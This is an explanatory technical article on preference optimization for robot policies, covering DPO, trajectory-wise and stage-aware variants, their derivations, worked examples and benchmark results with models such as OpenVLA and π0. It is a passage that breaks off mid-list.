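# Preference optimization of vision-language-action and diffusion robot policies

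## What does a comparison tell a robot policy that a demonstration does not?

Preference optimization fine-tunes a trained model with comparisons. A person or a program marks the better of two behaviours, and training makes the model more likely to produce behaviour of that kind. The best-known version, direct preference optimization (DPO), came out of work on language models in 2023. In robotics, the model is a policy, a neural network that turns camera images into movements. Since 2024, researchers have applied the method to large policies that had first learned to imitate human demonstrations. Unlike a demonstration, which shows a policy one way to do a task, a comparison also shows it a worse way, and preference optimization uses this extra information in training.

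In one task from *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced an open-source policy of the same name, a robot arm at a kitchen sink is instructed to "put eggplant into pot", with both objects in view of its camera. The gripper starts at a fixed point above the sink, so the arm has to reach sideways before it can grasp the eggplant and carry it to the pot. OpenVLA completed the task in ten out of ten trials, while Octo, an earlier policy, completed it in one. In a separate test of numerical precision, OpenVLA completed the same task in seven out of ten trials at the default precision. With so few trials, the difference between ten and seven can be chance.

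### The policies before preference training

OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model (VLA). *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai et al., 2025) defines the term broadly, as any model that generates actions from visual and linguistic input and builds on at least one large vision or language model. Most work on preferences uses a narrower kind, in which developers take a vision-language model already trained on internet images and text and train it further to output robot actions. The internet training matters because even the largest robot datasets hold only about a million examples. A VLA takes at least one camera image and an instruction, and some models also take the angles of the robot's joints. It outputs an action or an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions predicted at once. OpenVLA takes a single image and outputs seven numbers that describe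 how the gripper should move next. It learned from 970,000 demonstrations on many types of robot, so it is also a generalist robot policy, one that developers pretrain on many tasks and then adapt to particular ones.

Most vision-language models inside current VLAs have 2 to 4 billion parameters, according to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), and OpenVLA's 7 billion is at the upper end. For preference training, the form of a model's output matters more than its size, because the form determines how easy it is to compute the probability of an action.

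OpenVLA describes each movement of the gripper with seven numbers and writes each number as a discrete token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes text. It divides the range of each number into 256 equal bins, cutting the range off at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data so that a few extreme movements don't make all the bins coarse. Each bin has its own token, which replaces one of the 256 least used tokens in the language model's vocabulary. The network predicts the seven tokens in order, with a probability for each, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole action. DPO needs this probability, and a token-based policy provides it directly. However, this method is slow, and OpenVLA produces only about six actions per second on a high-end consumer graphics card.

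A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and cleans them up. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, train a network $\varepsilon_\theta$ by taking a demonstrated action sequence $A^0$, adding noise $\varepsilon^k$ of a randomly chosen strength $k$, and asking the network to predict the noise from the result and the observation $O$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \varepsilon^k - \varepsilon_\theta(O, A^0 + \varepsilon^k, k)\rVert^2$$

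At run time the policy starts with pure noise and subtracts the predicted noise step by step until an action sequence remains. On real robots Chi and colleagues used ten such steps, which took a tenth of a second. The robot carries out part of the sequence, looks again and replans. The random start helps when a task has several good solutions. In one of Chi and colleagues' tests, a robot could push a block from the left or the right, and the policy learned both ways and committed to one in each attempt. Octo also has a diffusion output. It has 93 million parameters and learned from 800,000 recorded episodes, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026).

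Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion. The network learns a velocity field, which gives at every point between noise and action the direction in which to move. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, built a VLA of 3.3 billion parameters this way. Training mixes a demonstrated chunk $A$ with noise $\epsilon$ to get $A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, where $\tau$ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the clean action), and fits the network's output to the straight-line velocity from one to the other:

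$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, O) - (A - \epsilon)\rVert^2$$

π0 generates actions by starting from noise and following the field in ten equal steps. This produces a chunk of 50 actions, which takes about one second to execute at the model's top rate of 50 actions per second. Neither π0 nor a diffusion policy outputs the probability of a given action, so preference methods for them need a substitute for that probability.

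Developers can revise a policy's output form later. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) replaced OpenVLA's token output with a small network that outputs continuous numbers directly.

### What imitation leaves out

All these policies learn first by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called behaviour cloning. For a token-based policy $\pi_\theta$, a demonstration that pairs observations $o_t$ with actions $a_t$ under an instruction $q$ adds this to the loss:

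$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, q)$$

Training on demonstrations raises the probability of whatever the demonstrator did at each moment. Diffusion and flow-matching policies use the squared-error losses above for the same purpose.

*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the first well-known application of DPO to VLAs, makes two objections to SFT, one of which is that it uses only successful attempts. Suppose the trained policy tries the eggplant task twenty times and closes the gripper too early in five of them. Those five recordings show exactly where the policy goes wrong, but SFT can't use them, because adding them to the training set would teach the policy to repeat the mistake. *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this objection to DAgger, an older method in which an expert corrects the policy in situations the policy has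 reached on its own, and the corrections are added to the training data. In DAgger a failure prompts the correction, but the training step still only imitates the expert.

Imitation can teach some of what comparisons teach, such as how to recover from mistakes. Black and colleagues observe that clean demonstrations rarely contain mistakes and so cannot teach recovery from them. They therefore pretrain on a large dataset of uneven quality, which includes mistakes and recoveries, and then fine-tune on clean data. The policy can draw on those recoveries when an object slips, but its only signal that a slip is worse than a clean grasp is that slips are rarer in the fine-tuning data.

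The other problem with demonstrations is that demonstrators have different aims, which the data doesn't record. One person lifts the eggplant high over the rim of the pot to be safe, while another takes the shortest path because it is quicker. SFT trains the policy to imitate both. A diffusion policy can keep the two routes separate instead of averaging them into a third that hits the rim, but its loss doesn't rank one above the other.

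The clearest evidence on mixed demonstrations predates VLAs. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared policies trained on 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator with policies trained on 300 by six operators of varying skill. On a task of fitting a square nut over a rod, plain behaviour cloning succeeded in 78.7% of attempts with the smaller set and 52.7% with the larger one. A network with memory succeeded in 84.0% and 78.0% respectively, so part of the drop came from the architecture. The operators differed in skill rather than in declared aims, so the result only indirectly supports Zhang and colleagues' claim.

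A second data set in the same study is closer to a set of comparisons, since it has one successful and one failed human attempt at moving a can into a bin from each starting position. Behaviour cloning, which imitates both, had a success rate of 64.0%, or 70.0% with memory. Two offline reinforcement learning algorithms that received the success labels did worse, at 44.7% and 6.0%, and the best of the six methods tested reached 75.3%. The data contained everything needed to tell good attempts from bad, but the algorithms of the time used little of that information, so a great deal depends on the loss.

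### From a comparison to a loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives its loss for text. The derivation carries over to robot policies if $x$ stands for the starting scene and instruction, and $y$ for a behaviour, which may be a single action, a chunk of actions or a whole attempt. The preferred behaviour is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$.

The derivation begins with a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every behaviour has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one behaviour to another depends only on the difference:

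$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If two options have equal rewards, each is preferred 50% of the time. The option with the higher reward is preferred 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and 95% when it is 3. The model allows for noisy judges, but it assumes that they all judge by the same reward. If one judge favours the safe route to the pot and another favours the quick one, the labels mix different aims, which is the same problem that SFT has with demonstrations.

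Next comes the goal of training. The policy $\pi$ should earn a high reward without moving far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the behaviours that $\pi$ produces, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy, normally the one that SFT produced. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes divergence from the reference, so a smaller value allows the policy to move further from it to increase the reward.

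This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimization of the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)$. One can rewrite that expression as $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$, with

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

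$Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence has its minimum, zero, when its two arguments are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This is the reference policy with each behaviour reweighted according to its reward. Suppose the reference policy gets the eggplant into the pot in one attempt out of five, and success is worth 1 and failure 0. The optimal policy then succeeds about 40% of the time with $\beta = 1$, about 65% with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. A behaviour with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward. In theory, preference optimization selects among behaviours the robot can already produce, which is why the quality of the imitation stage matters so much.

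The formula is no use as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward. It measures how much more likely a behaviour has become under the trained policy than under the reference, on a log scale multiplied by $\beta$. The second term is unknown, but it depends only on the starting situation. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and when both behaviours start from the same $x$ the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel. What remains contains only probabilities that a model can compute. Write $\rho_w$ for the probability of $y_w$ under the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\rho_l$ for the same ratio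 for $y_l$. Putting $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and maximizing the likelihood of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l\big)\big]$$

Before DPO, researchers usually fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons and then ran reinforcement learning against it. DPO replaces both stages with one classification problem over stored pairs. Training starts with $\pi_\theta$ equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If an update multiplies the likelihood of the good grasp by $e$ (about 2.7) and divides that of the early grasp by $e$, the loss falls to 0.60 with $\beta = 0.1$, the paper's default. At the same $\beta$, the two logarithms must differ by about 29 for the implied preference to reach 95%.

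The gradient shows what each pair does to the policy. With $\hat r_\theta$ for the implicit reward, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The term with $y_w$ raises the probability of the preferred behaviour, as SFT would. The term with $y_l$ lowers the probability of the rejected behaviour, which SFT does not do. The factor in front is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks once it ranks the pair correctly, so training concentrates on the comparisons it still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make a language model degenerate. One weakness of the loss is that it fixes only the gap between the two behaviours and leaves their absolute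 probabilities free.

### From text to robots

A language model changes only the text so far when it writes a word, but when a robot arm nudges an eggplant, physics determines the next image, and every later action responds to a scene that earlier actions helped make. Small deviations grow, so two attempts at a task may start in the same state and have very little in common afterward. Wu and colleagues point out that this makes training awkward, because each later state appears in only one of the two recordings and the data contain no better or worse alternative action for it.

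Even a shared starting state is hard to obtain on a robot. A developer can give a language model the same prompt repeatedly. For one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings of film reviews and used a classifier to rank them, which yielded 150,000 pairs with no human effort. On a real robot, Wu and colleagues have the arm rewind to an earlier pose while the operator views the earlier camera image in a virtual-reality headset and puts the objects back by hand. Rebuilding a scene in another laboratory is harder still. The OpenVLA team could only roughly match the original positions of the robot, sink and camera, and had to make a paper pot because they could not obtain the original. These differences matter for DPO because $Z(x)$ cancels only when both attempts start from the same state. If the eggplant lay in an easier spot in the preferred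 attempt, the loss credits the policy's actions with the effect of the easier spot.

Robot actions are also continuous. A language model chooses from a finite list and assigns a probability to each entry, and token-based VLAs do the same by dividing movements into bins. Diffusion and flow-matching policies have no such list. Wu and colleagues use the flow-matching training error in place of the missing log-probability, reasoning that a policy that reconstructs an action well also assigns it a high probability.

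Robot failures also have physical consequences, unlike a bad sentence, which can simply be discarded. A person has to pick up a dropped eggplant, and a collision can damage the gripper or the sink. Zhong and colleagues list the effort of resetting the scene and low interaction efficiency among the obstacles to reinforcement learning on real robots. Collecting comparisons involves the same difficulties. DPO can at least reuse a stored set of attempts many times, whereas task-reward reinforcement learning, which maximizes a numerical reward on the policy's own attempts, keeps needing new ones.

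### Where researchers test these policies

For those reasons, many of the published results come from simulators, which can restore a scene exactly. SIMPLER (or SimplerEnv) simulates two common robot set-ups, the Google Robot and the smaller WidowX arm used in the eggplant task. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built it to test policies trained on real data. Across six policies on Google Robot tasks, simulated and real success rates had an average correlation of 0.924. They aimed to reproduce the ranking of policies, and a policy's success rate on hardware may differ from its rate in SIMPLER. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their policies on data from the simulator itself, which the correlation does not cover.

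*LIBERO* (2023) introduced a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks for studying lifelong learning. VLA researchers mostly use it to test task success on four groups of tasks (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). The RoboMimic benchmark came out of the study by Mandlekar and colleagues. Its most common tasks are lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can into a bin (Can) and placing the square nut (Square), each with human demonstrations of known quality. Both benchmarks remain in use, for instance in *RoMAN-Flow* (2026).

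Trials on physical robots are the most convincing, but there are fewer of them than of any other kind. Zhang and colleagues ran 280, ten on each of 28 tasks. Wu and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and tested each resulting policy 100 times per task.

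## How does a comparison of two whole trajectories become a training loss?

DPO compares whole pieces of text, and the simplest way to apply it to a robot is to compare whole attempts at a task instead. Zhang and colleagues did this in November 2024 and called the result trajectory-wise preference optimization (TPO). A trajectory $\zeta$ is the record of one rollout: the first camera image $o_1$, the action $a_1$ that the policy chose in response, the next image, and so on up to the last step $T$. A preference pair is two trajectories, $\zeta_w$ and $\zeta_l$, in which the robot started from the same state with the same instruction $q$. Each pair gets a single label, and nobody marks which actions made the difference.

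### The probability of an attempt

The DPO loss needs the probability of each behaviour under the trained policy and under the reference policy. For a robot this looks out of reach, because the course of an attempt depends on physics as well as on the policy. If the eggplant is in the gripper at step 40, the policy chose suitable movements, but the friction between rubber and skin also had to hold. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at step $t$ and $P$ the chance that an action leads from one state to the next. The probability of the whole attempt is then

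$$p_\theta(\zeta) = P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,q)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Nobody knows $P$ for a gripper closing on a vegetable. Fortunately, DPO uses only the ratio between two policies' probabilities for the same recording. $P$ describes the world and stays the same whichever policy picks the actions, so every factor of $P$ appears once above and once below the fraction line and cancels. After taking the logarithm, a sum over actions remains:

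$$S(\zeta) = \log\frac{p_\theta(\zeta)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\zeta)} = \delta_1+\delta_2+\dots+\delta_T,\qquad \delta_t = \log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,q)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid o_t,q)$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the log-ratio of a single action.

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) shows this cancellation for language models that act over several turns, for example by shopping on a simulated website. Zhang and colleagues omit $P$ from the start and write a trajectory's probability as the product of its action probabilities, which leads to the same sum.

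OpenVLA uses seven tokens per action, so each action's log-ratio is a sum of seven token log-ratios. In one set of tests by Zhang and colleagues, the policy's attempts before preference training averaged about 73 steps in simulation and 142 on the real arm. The sum for a whole trajectory therefore has roughly 500 token terms in simulation and 1,000 on the real arm.

With $S$ in place of the single log-ratio, the loss has the same form as before:

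$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad m = \beta\big(S(\zeta_w)-S(\zeta_l)\big)$$

The number $m$ is the scaled margin. Its effect on training is easiest to see in the gradient for one pair:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big(\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid o^w_t,q)-\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^l_t\mid o^l_t,q)\Big)$$

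Every action in the preferred attempt receives the same upward weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, and every action in the rejected attempt receives an equal downward weight. Even a perfect approach to the eggplant therefore gets the downward weight if the attempt was rejected because the robot dropped it ten seconds later.

### Three steps and a hundred steps

In an example with $\beta = 0.1$ and three actions in each trajectory, the log-ratios partway through training are 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for the preferred actions and −0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 for the rejected ones. The sums are 0.6 and −0.4, a difference of 1.0, so the scaled margin is 0.1. The loss is about 0.644, down from 0.693 at the start of training, and the gradient weight is about 0.0475, down from 0.05. The second rejected action has become slightly more likely since training began, but the loss still pushes its probability down with the same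 weight as the other two rejected actions.

If both attempts last 100 actions and keep the same averages, 0.2 and about −0.13 per action, the policy has changed as much at each step as before. But the sums now differ by about 33, so the scaled margin is about 3.3 and the loss falls to 0.035. The gradient weight drops to about 0.0034, a fourteenth of its value for the short pair. Under this loss, the policy ranks the long pair correctly with 97% confidence, compared with 52% for the short one, so the long pair has little further effect on training.

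The cause is the penalty for leaving the reference policy. For whole trajectories the KL divergence adds up over the steps, so $\beta$ limits the total divergence for the entire attempt, and a longer attempt allows less of it per action. For an implied preference of 95%, the gap between preferred and rejected log-ratios must average 9.8 per action in the three-step pair, a probability ratio of about 18,000, but only 0.29 in the hundred-step pair, a ratio of 1.3. If a single early closing of the gripper caused the failure, the policy can satisfy the loss with small shifts in the other actions and leave that one almost unchanged.

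### Why later versions divide by length

The two attempts in a pair also tend to differ in length, since a failing robot often continues until the time limit. Suppose training has made every recorded action slightly less likely, with a log-ratio of −0.05 at each step, and the successful attempt has 70 steps and the failed one 140. The sums are −3.5 and −7.0, which gives a scaled margin of 0.35 in favour of the successful attempt, so the loss falls even though the policy has learned nothing about which behaviour is better.

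*STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum $S(\zeta)$ in TPO with the average $S(\zeta)/T$. The pair of 70 and 140 steps then has a margin of zero, and the three-step pair and the hundred-step pair both have a scaled margin of 0.033. Averaging also changes the effect of $\beta$. For two attempts of equal length, it is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by $T$, so a setting of 0.1 with a hundred steps corresponds to 0.001 in the summed loss, and the policy can move much further from its reference. A value of $\beta$ from a paper that sums therefore can't be used unchanged in code that averages.

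Shi and colleagues give a theoretical reason for normalizing. They replace the usual penalty on the policy's choices with a penalty on its occupancy measure $d(s,a)$, which records how often the policy visits each combination of state and action, with later visits counting less. The optimal solution then ties the reward of a step to the occupancy by

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{d^{*}(s,a)}{d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} + \beta\log Z$$

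where $Z$ is one constant for all states. Adding up an attempt of $T$ steps adds $\beta\log Z$ up to $T$ times. If one attempt is longer than the other, some copies are left over, and they bias the comparison by an amount that depends on the difference in length. Normalizing each sum by its length (in their case a discounted length) removes them.

Their final loss, DMPO, gives earlier actions more weight because they influence the chance of reaching every later state. Counting steps from zero, it multiplies the log-ratio of step $t$ by $\gamma^t(1-\gamma^{T-t})/(1-\gamma^T)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weights fall linearly from 1 at the first action to $1/T$ at the last. Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on text-based shopping, school science and household tasks, where a wrong first step can spoil everything after it. Robots may need a different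 weighting. Xu and colleagues observe that in picking and placing, reaching and carrying are easy, while grasping and placing demand precision. Weights that decline from the start would give the most weight to reaching, which is one of the easy parts.

### Collecting pairs in rounds

Zhang and colleagues have the policy produce its own training data in rounds, attempting every task several times in each. A program scores the attempts on success, on costs derived from the camera images and on the probability the policy assigns to them, then ranks them within each task. It pairs each of the best $m$ with each of the worst $m$, which gives $m^2$ pairs per task. The researchers fine-tune the policy on these pairs with the TPO loss, and the updated policy makes the next round's attempts. New attempts show the policy's current failures rather than mistakes in old recordings that it may no longer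 make.

The $m^2$ pairs add less new data than their number suggests because they reuse the same recordings. With $m=3$, six recordings yield nine pairs, and each recording appears in three of them. Zhang and colleagues collected five attempts per task and paired only the best with the worst, so $m$ was 1. On the real robot, 75 attempts across 15 tasks yielded 15 pairs, or 30 trajectories. In SimplerEnv they collected 80 attempts. In each round they trained for one pass over the data using LoRA, a common technique that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

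Five attempts don't always include a success. The starting policy succeeded in about 28% of its attempts at the simulated tasks it had trained on. If that rate held for every task, all five attempts would fail about one time in five, and the highest-scoring failure would become the preferred behaviour. That failure may still be worth reinforcing if it came close to the goal, but how good it is depends entirely on the scoring.

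The table below shows success rates in SimplerEnv after each round, in percent. The first row is calculated from the total gains Zhang and colleagues report. For unseen objects, they report a gain of 9 percentage points in their text but 8 in their tables, and 8 is used here.

| Round | Trained tasks | Unseen objects | New sizes and shapes | Reworded instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
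| Before TPO | 28.0 | 32.7 | 29.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| 1 | 43.0 | 40.7 | 41.8 | 47.0 | 43.1 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 40.3 | 44.3 | 49.5 | 44.8 |
| 3 | 45.5 | 40.7 | 44.5 | 49.0 | 44.9 |

The first round brought 13.6 of the 15.4 percentage points of average gain, the second added 1.7, and the third added almost nothing. Rates on the trained tasks come in steps of half a point, which is consistent with 200 trials. With 200 trials, each rate would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the improvement on those tasks after the first round, from 43.0% to 45.5%, could be chance. The evidence for iterating therefore comes mainly from the first round, which any offline method would also have.

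Zhang and colleagues attribute the flattening to the policy being close to convergence. A shortage of informative pairs is a less likely cause, because if success rates were equal across tasks, five attempts would include at least one success and one failure about 80% of the time at the start and 93% of the time at a success rate of 45%. The choice of reference policy may also play a part. Zhang and colleagues describe theirs as the SFT policy, and a fixed reference limits the total distance the policy can move. Wu and colleagues use the previous round's policy, so the limit resets each round, which allows both more improvement and more drift.

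### When the two attempts start differently

Like DPO, TPO requires both attempts to share a starting situation $x$ (the scene and the instruction), because the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels only then. Zhang and colleagues write $Z(\zeta)$ instead of $Z(x)$. Taken literally, this would give each trajectory its own constant, and the constants would not cancel. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026), which applies the same loss to language agents, uses $Z(q)$, a sum over all trajectories for one query. In the robot derivation, $Z$ must likewise be a sum over all trajectories for one instruction and starting scene.

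Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, $\beta$ is still 0.1, and the reference policy succeeds 80% of the time when the eggplant lies near the pot and 20% of the time when it lies in a corner of the sink. If the preferred attempt began near the pot and the rejected one in the corner, the terms that should have cancelled differ by about 0.14. This error is larger than the whole scaled margin in the three-step example, and it enters the loss as if the actions had caused it.

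Zhang and colleagues define their pairs as starting from the same initial state, but their published algorithm ranks attempts by task, and attempts at the same task can start with the objects in different places. Xu and colleagues require only that both attempts follow the same instruction. A developer can easily start both attempts from the same state in a simulator, and Wu and colleagues' rewinding procedure comes close to this on hardware. If the starting states don't match, a developer can instead estimate the extra term. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) explains that a method trained on single, unpaired answers has to learn this term because it never cancels.

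### When chance decides the outcome

A second condition is that the policy controls which trajectory occurs. Shi and colleagues argue that DPO's derivation breaks down over several turns. If the penalty compares the policies' choices state by state, each state has its own normalizing constant. After the first action, the two attempts pass through different states, so their constants don't cancel. TPO avoids this by treating the whole trajectory as one item with one constant. However, the solution it relies on reweights complete trajectories as if the policy could choose freely among them. A policy can choose how to grip an eggplant but not whether it slips. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula multiplies the odds of success by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, even if friction alone determines the outcome.

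One can write the resulting error down exactly. Let $V(s)$ be the best value that the penalized training goal allows from state $s$ onward, let the reward come only at the end, and assume that the policy observes the full state. If $S^*$ is the sum of log-ratios for the truly optimal policy, then

$$r(\zeta)=\beta\,S^{*}(\zeta)+V(s_1)+\sum_{t}\Big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big)$$

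The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse each next state turned out than expected given the action. In a deterministic environment, this sum is zero and $V(s_1)$ cancels between attempts with the same start, so TPO's derivation is exact. TPO still omits the sum when transitions are random, and so attributes the luck to the policy.

Suppose the robot makes the same good grasp in two attempts. This grasp holds nine times out of ten, and here it holds in the first attempt and slips in the second. For simplicity, a slip always means failure. The luck is $+0.1$ in the first attempt and $-0.9$ in the second. The difference of 1 accounts for the entire difference in reward, so the comparison contains no information about the policy. TPO still trains on it. The two recordings are nearly identical up to the slip and their gradients there mostly cancel, so the update comes mostly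 from what happened afterward. The policy becomes less likely to do what it did after the slip, even if that was a sensible try at picking the eggplant up again.

This error is probably small for much of robot manipulation. A physics simulator returns nearly the same result whenever it receives the same actions from the same state, so most of the variation between attempts comes from the policy's own sampling, which the derivation covers. A real arm moving a rigid object through free space is also close to deterministic. Chance enters mostly through contact, as in Wu and colleagues' tasks of pushing a USB plug into a socket with almost no clearance and packing a soft pencil case that changes shape whenever the robot touches it. In such tasks, differences too small to appear in the camera images can decide the outcome, and these are effectively random given what the policy observes.

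More data reduces the problem. Suppose one grasp succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%. If we pair one attempt of each and keep only the pairs with exactly one success, the worse grasp wins 27% of the time. Over hundreds of pairs, the better grasp still wins more often, but with a single pair per task, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the policy may learn to prefer the worse behavior for that task. Shi and colleagues concede that no loss can rigorously optimize the training goal in changing, multi-turn environments, and they call their own a good approximation.

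### Judging decisions instead of results

Whether luck distorts the loss also depends on what judges compare when they label trajectories. TPO assumes that they compare total rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tests the assumption that people instead compare regret, which is how far each stretch of behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions. Two stretches can collect the same reward even if one followed the best available route and the other wasted a good position. A regret model predicts that people will tend to prefer the first, whereas a reward model predicts no preference. In the paper's experiments, the regret model predicted real people's preferences better.

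*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) turns this assumption into a loss. It works with the advantage of an action, which is how much the action gains or loses compared with what the optimal policy would expect from the same state, and it uses the policy's own log-probabilities to stand for advantages. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) gives the version with a reference policy:

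$$A^{*}(s,a)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi^{*}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

Summing the advantages along a trajectory gives the same sum as in TPO, apart from discounting and with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. This derivation has no normalizing constant to cancel, so the two trajectories need not start from the same state. It also has no luck term, because an advantage already averages over what could happen next. The same formula is therefore sound under weaker conditions if the judge rates the decisions regardless of how they turned out.

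A person comparing two recordings may forgive, at least in part, a good grasp that slipped, but an automatic success check can't. Zhang and colleagues' ranking relies heavily on such a check, so the regret reading doesn't solve the problem of luck in their version. Shi and colleagues add that the contrastive loss accepts only pairs of equal-length trajectories, which rules out many pairs of a quick success and a long failure.

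### What whole trajectories cost

The gradient weight in TPO depends on sums over both attempts, so the computer can't finish calculating any step's gradient until it has processed all the steps. A straightforward program keeps the network's intermediate results for every step in memory until it has computed the loss. With a VLA of several billion parameters, these results soon exceed a graphics card's memory. Wu and colleagues recorded 50 states per second and trained on four cards with 96 GB each. Memory use peaked at about 90 GB per card, and in preference training each card processed five samples at a time, equivalent to a tenth of a second of recording.

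Their version of TPO therefore had to train on a subset of the states in each attempt, and Wu and colleagues note that the policy learned only part of the preferred behaviour as a result. Subsampling also changes the loss. If a program keeps ten of the hundred steps in the earlier example and doesn't scale the sum back up, the margin shrinks from 3.3 to about 0.33. In principle, the program can avoid the memory limit by first computing both sums without storing anything, which determines the gradient weight, and then going through the steps one at a time and adding up their gradients. This gives the same result as training on every step at once, but it requires evaluating the policy twice at each step.

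Wu and colleagues' method, which forms a comparison at each state, beat the trajectory-wise version by 3 to 7 percentage points in all eight combinations of four two-armed tasks and two base policies. They attribute the gap both to the subsampling and to the dilution of the learning signal over long trajectories. Their version of TPO differed from the original by using the flow-matching error in place of log-probabilities and adding a regularizer and an imitation term, so the result is better evidence about using whole trajectories than about Zhang and colleagues' exact method. Another baseline only imitated the human corrections, mixed into training in the same proportions. TPO's success rates ranged from 1 point below this baseline to 5 points above it, with an average of 2 points above. The rejected attempts therefore added little to imitating the corrections when whole trajectories were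 compared.

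## How can credit and blame be assigned to parts of a trajectory?

TPO labels a whole attempt at once, so it lowers the probability of the good actions in a failed attempt along with the bad ones. It can also give the same rejected label to an attempt that left the eggplant on the rim of the pot and one in which the gripper never touched the eggplant, so the policy can't learn which came closer to success. *Temporal GRPO* (2026), which addresses the same problem in reinforcement learning, calls it trajectory-level credit aliasing, because attempts that went differently at different stages get the same training signal.

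For language models, *ForkGRPO* (2026) measures how often such labels are wrong by estimating how each segment of an answer changes the expected final reward. About 8% to 38% of the segments in failed answers raised the expected reward, and about 1% to 5% of those in successful answers lowered it. The share of good segments in failed robot attempts could be higher, because a robot that fails at a late step has already got through the earlier ones.

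With enough preference pairs, TPO can learn which actions to favor without labels for individual stages or actions. Good reaching occurs in both successful and failed attempts, so the updates that raise and lower its probability roughly cancel. Closing the gripper too early occurs mostly in failures, so it becomes less likely. But robot datasets often contain only a few dozen pairs per task, so researchers have tried to learn more from each attempt by labelling its stages or individual actions.

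### Comparing stage by stage

Xu and colleagues published stage-aware TPO (STA-TPO) in December 2025. It uses hand-written rules to cut each attempt into stages. Picking and placing has four:

- Reaching ends when the gripper touches the object.
- Grasping ends when the object rises above a small height.
- Transport ends when the object comes within a set distance of the goal.
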